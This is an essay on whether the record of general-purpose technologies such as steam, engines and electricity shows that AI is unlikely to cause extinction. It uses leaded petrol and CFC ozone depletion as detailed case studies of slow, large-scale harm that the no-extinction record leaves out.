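# Climate change, ozone depletion and leaded fuel in the safety record of general-purpose technologies

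## The argument from a clean safety record, and the objection to it

Steam power, the combustion engine and electricity changed how most people work, travel and heat their homes, and none of them wiped out humanity. Some people argue from this history that artificial intelligence (AI), a technology of the same broad kind, will probably turn out the same way. But the same history includes worldwide damage. Burning coal, oil and gas has warmed the planet. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators, thinned the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Lead in petrol poisoned people through car exhaust for decades. Humanity survived all of this damage, and how much the damage should count in a forecast about AI depends on what the forecaster is trying to measure.

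A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that makes other inventions possible. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term this meaning, which is now standard in economics. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar later compiled a list of such technologies that goes back to the domestication of plants and includes the steam engine, the internal combustion engine, electricity and the computer.

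The argument also relies on two terms from forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case to estimate a probability. A car insurer has never seen a new customer drive, so it bases the price on accidents among similar drivers with similar cars. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. A couple planning an outdoor wedding in mid-June may find that it rained on that date in nine of the last thirty years. They can reasonably start from a 30 per cent chance of rain and revise it when the weather forecast comes out.

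### The argument in premises

In these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. No general-purpose technology has so far caused human extinction.
3. Without better evidence, the estimate for a new case should start from the base rate in its reference class.
4. So the estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction should start low.

The no-extinction record in premise 2 is not in dispute. Even Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about how inventions might ruin civilization, finds no case of a human civilization that destroyed itself with its own technology. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. The conclusion is also modest. It concerns a starting point, and "low" does not mean zero, since a short run of harmless cases is compatible with a fair amount of risk. How much depends on the arithmetic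 and on how one treats near misses. The argument relies mostly on premise 3, which raises two difficult questions: whether general-purpose technologies are the right comparison class for AI, and whether extinction is the right outcome to count.

### Who argues this way

The numbered version is a reconstruction, and several people who might seem to hold it argue something else.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt observes that people have developed many technologies and that none has caused a catastrophe, which he defines as an event that kills at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade. He infers that the presence of technology alone cannot raise the risk far above the historical base rate. He does not conclude that AI is safe, because it can share properties with the causes of past catastrophes. He identifies those causes as large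 natural events, self-replicating organisms new to their victims, and coordinated groups of people seeking land or power. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly to new data, and developers can train them to coordinate. Steinhardt gives these properties more weight than the fact that AI is a technology.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, are often associated with a broader claim that technologies generally turn out well and the fears about them turn out wrong. Andreessen's stated reason for dismissing extinction, however, is the nature of AI rather than a base rate. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him as calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not a living being with an evolved drive to survive. He uses history to explain why people worry.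 According to NAB Amplify, a site for the broadcasting industry, he sees the alarm over AI as a "moral panic" of the sort that often greets new technologies, and he describes AI as under human ownership and control "like any other technology".

His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later the same year, goes further. Hagy (2023) reported in *Fortune* on his call to get past the fear in the myth of Prometheus. The text, on the website of his investment firm, a16z, lists the claim that technology "ruins the environment" under the heading "Lies". That is hard to reconcile with global warming or the thinning of the ozone layer.

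LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued from false alarms at the Munk Debate on AI in 2023. He recalled Socrates's complaint that writing would weaken memory, the Catholic Church's resistance to the printing press, and the old belief that passengers could not breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. These examples are weaker evidence than a count of extinctions, because the list includes only warnings that failed. Anyone could also list technologies that proved dangerous, such as passenger airships and asbestos. LeCun's cases show that people sometimes fear a new technology wrongly, but they don't show how often.

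Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower claim in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. It may transform the economy, but it will take decades, because firms and institutions have to reorganise before they gain much from it. They cite the electric dynamo. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics, and they arrived only once factory owners had redesigned whole plants around production lines. This comparison is about speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of past cases to estimate the probability of catastrophe. They do not argue from the base rate because, they write, an insurer can consult past car accidents but there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk.

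The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that the way organisations adopt technology is a reason to doubt a catastrophic loss of control over AI. A system that took its instructions too literally, it argues, would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. The essay also discusses harms short of catastrophe at some length, citing the working conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution as the precedent. One critic replies in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects do not show that a technology is normal, since the effects may be gradual only at first.

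In disputes known as reference-class tennis, each side answers the other's comparison with one that suits it better. An optimist compares AI to electricity and the internet, and an opponent answers with peoples and species that met a more capable newcomer. Bostrom points out that European ships and weapons were ruinous for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia, and Steinhardt uses the extinction of species as one of his two reference classes. About a third of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, and human hunters were probably a main cause. To make progress, the two sides have to argue about which shared features affect the outcome rather than add more examples, and a comparison may hold for one outcome and fail for another. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes a writer who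 accepts AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology in its economic effects so far, but not in its risks, because its capabilities emerge in ways that those of earlier technologies did not.

### What a count of extinctions leaves out

Even if AI belongs in the same class as steam power and electricity, the objection from slow harm still applies, because it concerns whether the outcomes of those technologies were as safe as the argument claims.

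If the safety record counts only human extinction, every general-purpose technology scores zero. The combustion engine would score zero even if refiners had never put lead in petrol, or if the lead had done ten times the damage. Climate change does not alter the score for steam power, and ozone depletion does not alter the score for any technology. The record therefore cannot be used to determine how much harm short of extinction these technologies have caused.

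Most of what the table leaves out is slow harm, which spreads over many people, builds up over years or decades, and is hard to trace to its cause in any single case. A child with lead in their blood may do badly at school, but no doctor can show that the child would have done well without it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media in a similar way. Investigators can usually tell which product failed in a crash, whereas researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms have affected society.

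This version of the objection draws on several authors, none of whom was trying to refute the numbered argument above. The historical cases come mainly from the literature on "bite-back" effects, which occur when an innovation has effects that nobody expected or intended. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, takes the idea from Edward Tenner's 1996 book *Why Things Bite Back* and develops it in Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* Mokyr argues that many inventions have a "narrow epistemic base", meaning that they work before anyone understands why, so their makers cannot foresee what else they will do. He calls the rise of fossil fuels "the mother of all bite-back effects". Lead additives cured engine knock but turned out to be highly toxic, and CFCs were effective in spray cans but harmed the ozone layer. His list also includes asbestos, the insecticide DDT and the Haber-Bosch process,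 which takes nitrogen from the air to make fertiliser. By 2000 about 40 per cent of the protein in the world's crops depended on that process, while nitrogen from the fields was feeding algae blooms and creating "dead zones" in coastal waters.

Mokyr also identifies an error in measures of past productivity growth that resembles the one in the safety record. Economists count what factories produced but leave out the clean air and stable climate that production used up, because nobody owned those things or charged for them, so measured growth is too high. Economists call harm that falls on people other than those who make or use a product an externality. A history of technology that counts every externality short of extinction as zero likewise makes the record look better than it was.

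Mokyr also does not expect the correction to happen by itself. Those who cause the damage have little reason to pay for a remedy when the harm falls on a large population, so regulators or courts have to make them act. The remedy may then cause new problems. He thinks planetary damage, such as climate change and ozone loss, is much harder to deal with than local damage, since a single country or city can act against asbestos or leaded petrol within its own borders.

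Mokyr is not a pessimist about AI, though. He finds it hard to see how AI could threaten humanity's existence in the way that thermonuclear weapons do. He worries more that it could erode trust in institutions and sources of information until democratic society fails, and he thinks people lack the scientific basis to estimate its bite-back effects at all. He proposes to remedy the harms of technology with better technology, guided by good institutions.

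Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball would be a technology that destroys, by default, the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many white balls and some grey ones, and Bostrom considers the total effect so far overwhelmingly positive. The no-extinction record covers only black balls, so it leaves out the harm from grey ones. In one of the dangers he describes, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and their combined actions devastate civilization without any villain or single disastrous decision. He names this type "worse global warming", after an imaginary world in which the climate reacts to carbon dioxide several times more strongly than it really does.

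A defender of the record can answer that nobody ever classed a petrol additive as a general-purpose technology. That is fair, but refiners added lead to make combustion engines run better, so anyone who credits the engine with the mobility it brought should also count the harm from leaded fuel against it. Counting the harm from CFCs against a general-purpose technology is more open to dispute, because they came out of industrial chemistry, which is a whole field of industry rather than a single invention.

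A more serious reply is that the argument was always about extinction, so a forecaster estimating the chance that AI ends the human species may feel entitled to ignore a poison that never threatened to do so. This reply largely succeeds against the numbered conclusion, because a harm that stayed far below extinction does not, by its size alone, raise the starting estimate for extinction. Such a harm is still evidence against moving from "unlikely to cause extinction" to "unlikely to do great harm", a step that is easy to take without noticing. Slow harm also bears on extinction itself if some past cases came close to a far worse result, or if many smaller harms can weaken a society until it collapses, which is the idea behind accumulative risk.

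### Four yardsticks for catastrophe

Forecasters have set different thresholds for catastrophe between ordinary misfortune and extinction. Bostrom sets his, "civilizational devastation", below extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance, and he thinks something well short of extinction would. Steinhardt needs a definition that includes enough historical events to yield a rate. The Forecasting Research Institute needed one for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, some of them experts in particular risks and others "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction.

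| Yardstick | What must happen | Time limit | Deaths required among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans remain | None | 8 billion |
| Civilizational devastation (Bostrom) | 15 per cent of people die, or world output falls by more than half for over a decade | None for the deaths | 1.2 billion |
| Strict catastrophe (Steinhardt) | 1 per cent of people die | Less than a decade | 80 million |
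| Tournament catastrophe (Forecasting Research Institute) | 10 per cent of people die | Five years | 800 million |

The time limits can exclude harms that kill enough people to meet the thresholds but do so slowly. In a world of 8 billion, a hypothetical pollutant that killed 2 million people a year for fifty years would kill 100 million, or 1.25 per cent of humanity. That is more than Steinhardt's threshold requires, but the pollutant would not qualify because it would kill only 20 million people, or 0.25 per cent, in any ten years. The tournament's definition would exclude far deadlier harms. A harm that killed a tenth of humanity at an even pace over fifty years would take 800 million lives, but only 80 million in any five-year period, a tenth of the number required.

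Lifting the time limit would not solve the problem in Steinhardt's case. He also keeps a looser list of 85 events that killed at least 0.1 per cent of humanity, whatever their duration: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. He compiled it from Wikipedia's lists of those kinds of event, after finding that technological disasters had much smaller death tolls. But a list of disasters would naturally include an explosion or a burst dam, and probably not decades of exhaust fumes, which have no date or name. Steinhardt also classes climate change as a "large-scale natural event" when he discusses modern threats, so warming caused by fossil fuels does not count against technology.

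The tournament's organisers seem to have foreseen the effect of their own threshold. A commenter in an online discussion quotes their report as explaining that, on expert advice, they asked no questions about catastrophe or extinction from climate change because its effects would come too slowly to kill 10 per cent of people within five years. In the quoted passage, they add that climate experts in pilot interviews considered extinction from climate change extremely unlikely. This second reason is unrelated to speed and supports the defenders of the no-extinction record. The tournament did include climate change, which the Forecasting Research Institute names among the tournament's topics. Forecasters can be asked about extinction, however. *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* recounts how the forecasting company Good Judgment put 22 questions on long-term climate risk to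 its superforecasters for the Forethought Foundation, with human extinction among the subjects.

Bostrom's threshold sets no deadline for deaths, so a slow harm can meet it if it grows large enough. He judges that none has, and that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball. Leaded petrol, CFCs and carbon dioxide still score zero by his measure, but because they have done too little damage so far rather than because they act slowly.

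## Leaded petrol: how it harmed people and how many

Refiners added lead to petrol to prevent knock, which happens when part of the fuel in an engine ignites by itself before the flame from the spark reaches it. A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark lights it. Higher compression gets more work from each litre of fuel, but it also heats the mixture, which makes knock more likely. Knock produces a metallic rattle, reduces power and can damage the pistons. A fuel's octane number measures how well it resists knock. Tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid with one lead atom in each molecule, raised the octane number cheaply. It breaks down in the hot cylinder into tiny particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the chain of reactions that causes self-ignition. Usually less than a gram of lead per litre was enough to let carmakers build engines with higher compression.

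Most of the lead then had to leave the engine, because deposits would have fouled the valves and spark plugs. Manufacturers blended in compounds of chlorine and bromine, which turned the lead into salts that escaped through the exhaust into the street.

People breathed in the finest lead particles, and the rest settled on roads, soil, crops and household dust. Lead is an element and never breaks down, so it stayed there. Small children took in the most for their size, since they play on the ground and put their hands in their mouths. They also absorb four to five times as much of the lead around them as adults do, according to *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*, a review of the leaded fuel that small aircraft still burn.

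### What lead does in the body

Lead does much of its damage by taking the place of calcium, which disrupts cell growth and signalling between nerve cells. It can do this because both metals readily form ions with a double positive charge, as *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis* (Higney, Hanley and Moro, 2022) explains. The paper cites studies that link lead to slower nerve conduction, damage to the insulating sheath around nerve fibres, and less brain matter. The harm is worst in the womb and early infancy, when the brain is still forming.

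In adults, the main concern is damage to the heart and blood vessels. Lead promotes reactive molecules that injure the lining of the arteries, disrupts the calcium signals that control the muscle in artery walls, and strains the kidneys. According to *Essential and Toxic Elements in Cardiovascular Disease*, these effects raise blood pressure and help fatty plaque build up.

The skeleton also takes up lead as if it were calcium, holds it for decades and slowly releases it into the blood. A blood test mostly shows recent exposure, while bone shows exposure over a lifetime. Blood levels fell as countries gave up leaded petrol, but bone levels did not peak until about 2001, according to Air Quality News' *Lead exposure linked to 3.5 million heart disease deaths globally*. People who grew up with leaded petrol therefore carry some of the risk into old age. That risk may include dementia. The University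 of Michigan School of Public Health's *Cumulative lead exposure linked to increased Alzheimer’s and dementia risk* describes a 2026 study in which Americans in the top quarter for bone lead had nearly three times the risk of Alzheimer's disease of those in the bottom quarter. Other differences between the two groups may explain part of this association.

### Children's intelligence

Doctors had known for centuries that a large dose of lead causes colic, brain damage and death. It was harder to establish whether a small dose harmed children who seemed well. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) notes that before 1970, undue exposure meant 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), a level that often causes visible illness.

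In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues measured the lead in children's milk teeth. Dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, shows past exposure that a single blood test would miss. None of the children had signs of lead poisoning. But those with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ tests and on tests of verbal and auditory processing, and behaved worse at school, as *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* recounts. This kind of comparison cannot rule out that children in poorer homes had more lead and lower scores for separate reasons. Later researchers therefore followed children from birth and recorded more about their families.

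Lanphear and his colleagues pooled seven such studies, from Boston, Cincinnati, Cleveland, Rochester, Mexico City, Port Pirie in Australia, and Yugoslavia. They had data on 1,333 children, whom the original teams had followed from birth or infancy until the age of five to ten. The analysis adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, and a score for how stimulating the home was. The IQ loss was steepest at the lowest doses:

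| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | Estimated IQ loss | Loss per µg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 points | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 points | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 points | 0.11 |

These figures come from a logarithmic curve. The IQ loss is about 2.7 points multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two blood lead levels, so each doubling lowers IQ by about 1.9 points, whether from 5 to 10 µg/dL or from 10 to 20. Lanphear and colleagues found no threshold below which lead was harmless, but the evidence is thinner at low levels because only 103 of the children had never exceeded 7.5 µg/dL. IQ fell significantly more steeply with rising blood lead in those children than in the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers divided the children at 10 µg/dL instead.

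Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who had worked on one of the original studies, objected to the pooled analysis in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (Ernhart, 2006). She pointed out that it relied on the blood test taken closest to the IQ test because that measure had the strongest association with IQ, and she argued that the association might reflect family circumstances that the analysis had not controlled for well. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* that the team had agreed in advance to choose the measure this way, when Ernhart was still a member. Their reply addresses the suspicion that the team picked its results afterwards, but it does not address the concern about confounding.

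Quasi-experiments, in which something unrelated to a family's circumstances changes a child's exposure to lead, are better suited to resolving it. The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* counts eleven of them on lead and test scores and considers the effect causal. The effect may be somewhat smaller than the pooled study implies. *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning*, by Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues, corrects for journals' tendency to publish striking results and estimates a learning loss of 0.12 standard deviations per logarithmic unit of blood lead. On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, that would be 1.8 points rather than 2.7, though school learning and IQ are not the same.

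### How far American blood lead followed petrol

National health surveys in the United States began measuring blood lead in 1976. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) combined four decades of these surveys, covering 11,616 children aged one to five, and found that blood lead levels fell along with yearly sales of leaded petrol. The share of children with more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood was 99 per cent among those born between 1976 and 1980, 24 per cent among those born between 1991 and 1995, and about 1 per cent among those born between 2011 and 2015.

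The fact that two curves fell over the same years does not prove that one caused the other, since exposure from paint and other sources was falling too. Evidence from Shanghai is more persuasive because lead levels there fell within a year, too little time to replace a city's paint and pipes. When the city began to phase out leaded petrol in 1997, 57.8 per cent of its children had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood. A year later the share was 25.7 per cent, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*.

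McFarland and his co-authors then estimated how much intelligence Americans had lost. They inferred blood levels from petrol sales for children born before the surveys began, and applied a version of Lanphear's curve to everyone born since 1940. They estimated that the people alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 each. Those born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points. The total depends on both models, so any error in the Lanphear curve carries over into it. It also covers lead from every source, although McFarland and his co-authors describe petrol as the dominant one from the 1940s until the late 1980s.

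A loss of 2.6 IQ points would be unnoticeable in any one person, but it matters among people with low scores. Over 7 per cent of those born between 1966 and 1975 had blood lead levels above 30 µg/dL as children. They lost an average of 7.4 points, enough to move some people with already low scores into the range of intellectual disability.

### Lead and crime

Some researchers have credited the removal of lead with as much as 90 per cent of the fall in violent crime since its late-twentieth-century peak. This is plausible because studies link childhood lead exposure to aggression, impulsiveness and poor results at school. Higney and his co-authors tested the idea by pooling 542 estimates from 24 studies. They found clear signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with large effects were more likely to be published, and corrected for it. The corrected average implied that a 10 per cent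 fall in lead goes with a fall of about 1.1 per cent in crime. By that estimate, falling lead cut the American homicide rate by 10 per cent from its peak. The actual rate fell by more than half, so other causes would account for about four-fifths of the decline.

Even this may be too high. When Higney and colleagues kept only the studies with quasi-experimental designs, the effect was close to zero. Their later published version attributed between 7 and 28 per cent of the fall in homicide to lead, according to Discover. Lead may have contributed to crime, but the evidence is too weak to include a figure for crime in the damage from leaded petrol.

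### Deaths from heart disease

Estimates of deaths from lead differ far more than estimates of IQ loss. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the causes of death and illness in every country, attributed 0.90 million deaths worldwide to lead in 2019, up from 0.53 million in 1990 (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure*). Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, working with the World Bank, estimated that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from cardiovascular disease alone in 2019. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (2023), Pure Earth's summary of their paper, also reports that the world's children under five lost 765 million IQ points.

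The sixfold gap in deaths comes from how each team estimated deaths from blood lead levels. The levels themselves were the same, because Larsen and Sánchez-Triana took theirs from the Global Burden of Disease study, according to Gotkine (2023), in *Lead Exposure Poses Considerable Global Health, Economic Burden*. The Global Burden of Disease team counted the cardiovascular deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana used a direct relationship between blood lead and cardiovascular death, which also includes deaths from other ways lead damages the arteries.

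The relationship between blood lead and cardiovascular death is uncertain. A level of 5 µg/dL, roughly the average in low- and middle-income countries, is estimated to make death from cardiovascular disease 1.5 times as likely, with a range from 1.1 to 1.9. If everyone in a population had that level, lead would account for (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or a third, of its cardiovascular deaths, with a range from 9 to 47 per cent. Blood lead levels are also uncertain because many countries have never measured them, as MDedge also notes.

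The Center for Global Development checked the estimate of 5.5 million deaths against the only two quasi-experiments it could find on lead and adult deaths. One compared death rates by exposure to lead from American race tracks, where cars ran on leaded petrol. Scaled up to 5 µg/dL, its result implies a doubling of cardiovascular risk, somewhat more than Larsen and Sánchez-Triana assumed. This is a bold extrapolation, since the tracks changed children's blood lead by only about 0.1 µg/dL and the calculation multiplies the effect by fifty. The other study linked lead water pipes in early life to a 1 per cent reduction in age at death, but had no blood measurements to compare. The Center called the 5.5 million "big, but not implausible", which seems fair.

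Newer work has raised the lower estimate. In March 2026 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which coordinates the Global Burden of Disease study, attributed 3.5 million cardiovascular deaths in 2023 to lead. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Lead exposure a far bigger risk to heart health than realised*, gives this as almost 6 per cent of all deaths. The researchers followed more than 42,000 American adults and related their risk of death to lead in bone. Compared with pre-industrial levels, the risk of cardiovascular death was 16 per cent higher at 10 micrograms per gram and 41 per cent higher at 25 micrograms. Air Quality News says that this team, too, now counts damage beyond blood pressure, so the main reason for the old gap between the estimates no longer holds. Applying American risks to the rest of the world remains a large assumption.

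### How much of this was petrol

The worldwide figures include lead from paint, water pipes, battery recycling, cookware and cosmetics, so none is a count of deaths from leaded petrol alone. Larsen told AFP (2023) that researchers were "still a little in the dark" about how much each source contributes.

The share of lead's harm that comes from petrol probably differs between young and old. Children under five in 2019 were born after nearly every country had stopped selling leaded petrol, yet Pure Earth reports that those in low- and middle-income countries lost an average of 5.9 IQ points to lead, as many as the worst-affected Americans of the petrol era. Some of that loss may come from old exhaust lead in soil, but much must come from other sources. Pure Earth's survey of 5,000 samples of consumer goods and food in 25 developing countries found high rates of contamination in metal pots,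 ceramics, paint and toys. Adults who die of heart disease today, by contrast, have lead in their bones from the decades of leaded petrol, and Air Quality News attributes much of the long-term burden to that petrol.

Flaking paint caused most of the severe childhood poisonings that American doctors saw in the 1950s and 1960s, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. Petrol gave almost every child a smaller dose. Because the first few micrograms do the most damage, these smaller doses could lower children's IQ more in total. On the Lanphear curve, ten children whose blood lead rises from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL lose 39 IQ points between them, while one child whose blood lead rises from 2.4 to 30 µg/dL loses 6.9.

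### Catastrophe, near miss or large harm

Steinhardt's strict threshold, 1 per cent of humanity in under a decade, gives a yardstick for these deaths. Holding each yearly estimate constant for a full ten years, slightly longer than he allows, gives the following totals for lead from all sources:

| Estimate | Deaths per year | Deaths in ten years | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Burden of Disease for 2019, in Zhou and colleagues | 0.9 million | 9 million | 0.11% |
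| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation for 2023, in Air Quality News | 3.5 million | 35 million | 0.44% |
| Larsen and Sánchez-Triana for 2019, in Pure Earth | 5.5 million | 55 million | 0.69% |
| Needed to reach the threshold | 8 million | 80 million | 1% |

Every estimate of deaths from lead is below the stricter threshold, and petrol's share, which is unknown, is lower still. All three totals would exceed the 0.1 per cent that Steinhardt required for his looser list of wars, famines and epidemics. The comparison with a war is imperfect because deaths attributable to lead are premature deaths, often in later life.

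On the highest estimate, lead from all sources would have needed to kill about 45 per cent more people to reach the 1 per cent threshold. Someone who accepts that estimate could reasonably call lead a near miss for a catastrophe in Steinhardt's sense, since heavier use might have caused the additional deaths. The death toll was far below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity, or 1.2 billion people. At 5.5 million deaths a year, lead would take more than two centuries to kill that many.

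Leaded petrol did very great harm, but no plausible change in circumstances would have brought it close to causing human extinction. Lead does not spread from person to person, and vehicles stop emitting it once refiners stop adding it to petrol. Most of the deaths are from heart disease, largely after people have had their children, so even a much higher toll would not have stopped humans from reproducing. A far larger dose would also have made people visibly ill, and the cause would have been harder to overlook.

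## CFCs and the ozone layer: how close the world came to losing it

CFCs, unlike leaded petrol, were almost harmless to the people who handled them. Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind tetraethyl lead, also led the work that introduced CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs damaged the ozone layer, high above the ground, which few of their users had ever thought about.

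Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 11 to 50 kilometres up. When the ozone layer thins, more of the sun's ultraviolet (UV) light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025). The atmosphere contains very little ozone. Scientists measure it in Dobson units, and 100 units equal a layer 1 millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026). A typical reading is about 300 units, or 3 millimetres.

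### How one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

A CFC molecule consists of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, joined by strong bonds. It does not burn, and it hardly reacts with anything in the human body or in a refrigerator. The same stability keeps it in the air after it leaks. Rain does not wash it out, because it barely dissolves in water, and the reactive molecules that remove most pollutants from the lower atmosphere hardly react with it. It can drift for as long as a century. Eventually winds carry it above most of the ozone, where the UV light is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom.

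That atom then starts a cycle, which the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen wrote out in general form. Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, used the letter X for any of several substances that can drive it. With chlorine (Cl) the steps are:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- O₃ + sunlight → O + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂
- Net result: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from one ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). Sunlight splits a second ozone molecule and frees another oxygen atom. When that atom meets the chlorine monoxide, the two oxygen atoms pair up, releasing the chlorine to react with more ozone. The cycle turns two molecules of ozone into three of ordinary oxygen and leaves the chlorine unchanged, so the chlorine acts as a catalyst.

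A chlorine atom can go through this cycle thousands of times before it reacts with something else, usually methane or nitrogen dioxide, and forms a harmless compound. Chemists call these compounds reservoirs because they store chlorine that can later become active again. The two main ones are hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Because each atom does so much damage, even tiny amounts of chlorine matter. Crutzen estimated the chlorine in the stratosphere at about three parts per billion, some six times the natural level.

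### Why the hole opened over Antarctica

Factories and consumers released most CFCs in the northern hemisphere, and winds spread the gases around the world. Yet the worst ozone loss, which scientists reported in 1985, occurred over the South Pole in spring. The cycle above cannot explain this loss because it requires free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only high in the stratosphere. The Antarctic ozone disappeared lower down, where most of the chlorine should have been in reservoir compounds.

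The explanation begins with the polar night. With no sunlight to warm it, the air over Antarctica cools for months. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, keeps out milder air from lower latitudes. Temperatures in the stratosphere fall below −80°C, according to the Nobel Foundation's page on *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*, which Crutzen shared with Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland. Clouds then form in air that is normally too dry for them, and their particles provide surfaces on which the two reservoirs react with each other:

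- HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the cloud particles, which removes the nitrogen that would otherwise bind the chlorine again. Little ozone is lost yet, because it is still dark. When the sun returns in August and September, it splits the chlorine gas into single atoms, and a second cycle begins that needs no free oxygen atoms:

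- 2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂
- ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
- Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂
- Net result: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

The loss continues until the vortex breaks up later in spring and ozone-rich air flows in. The "hole" is a region where the ozone layer is very thin, by convention below 220 Dobson units. Its formation requires extreme cold, isolated air and sunlight as well as chlorine. The Arctic is usually warmer and its vortex less stable, so it loses less ozone.

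Molina and Rowland did not know about these cloud reactions when they predicted a gradual loss of ozone in 1974. In cold enough air, the reactions let chlorine destroy ozone much faster than the two had predicted.

### Two simulations of a world without a ban

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out CFCs before the world could see how much damage unchecked emissions would do to the ozone layer. Researchers estimate what the treaty prevented using world-avoided models, which simulate what would have happened if emissions had kept growing.

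The best-known simulation is by Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*. They assumed that nobody ever regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and that production kept growing by 3 per cent a year, which multiplies it by ten between 1987 and 2065. Their model let chemistry, winds and sunlight affect one another, as NASA's *What Would have Happened to the Ozone Layer* describes. This matters because ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing it changes the temperature and winds, which in turn affect the remaining ozone.

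In the simulation, the world had lost about 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020. By around 2040 the global average had fallen below 220 Dobson units, the level that now defines the ozone hole. By 2065 two-thirds of the ozone was gone, with a hole over each pole all year round. UV light in a city such as Washington could cause sunburn in five minutes.

In the tropics, by contrast, ozone in the lower stratosphere stayed constant until about 2053 in Newman and colleagues' simulation, then fell almost to zero by 2058 as emissions continued their steady increase. Air was rising faster over the tropics, expanding and cooling as it rose. Eventually it became cold enough for the kind of surface reactions that cause the Antarctic hole.

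In the simulation, the UV light that causes sunburn more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes by 2060. DNA-damaging UV light increased by about 650 per cent by 2065. It rose more because DNA damage depends more on the shortest wavelengths, which ozone is best at blocking.

The model did not include the sea-surface warming that CFCs, which are strong greenhouse gases, would cause. It also did not fully represent the effect of extra UV light on the chemistry of the lower atmosphere. *It's official*, a blog review of the paper, identifies both gaps and still considers the main result clear. The exact date of the tropical collapse is less certain than the large global loss because it depends on how the simulated winds and temperatures respond to conditions far outside anything scientists have observed.

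Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, examined what so much UV light would do to plants. They also assumed that CFC use would have risen by 3 per cent a year, according to UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*. They linked a model of ozone and climate to models of plant growth and the carbon cycle. UV light stunts plants, which then take less carbon dioxide out of the air. Nobody has seen a forest grow under UV light that strong, so they tried a range of assumptions about how sensitive plants are.

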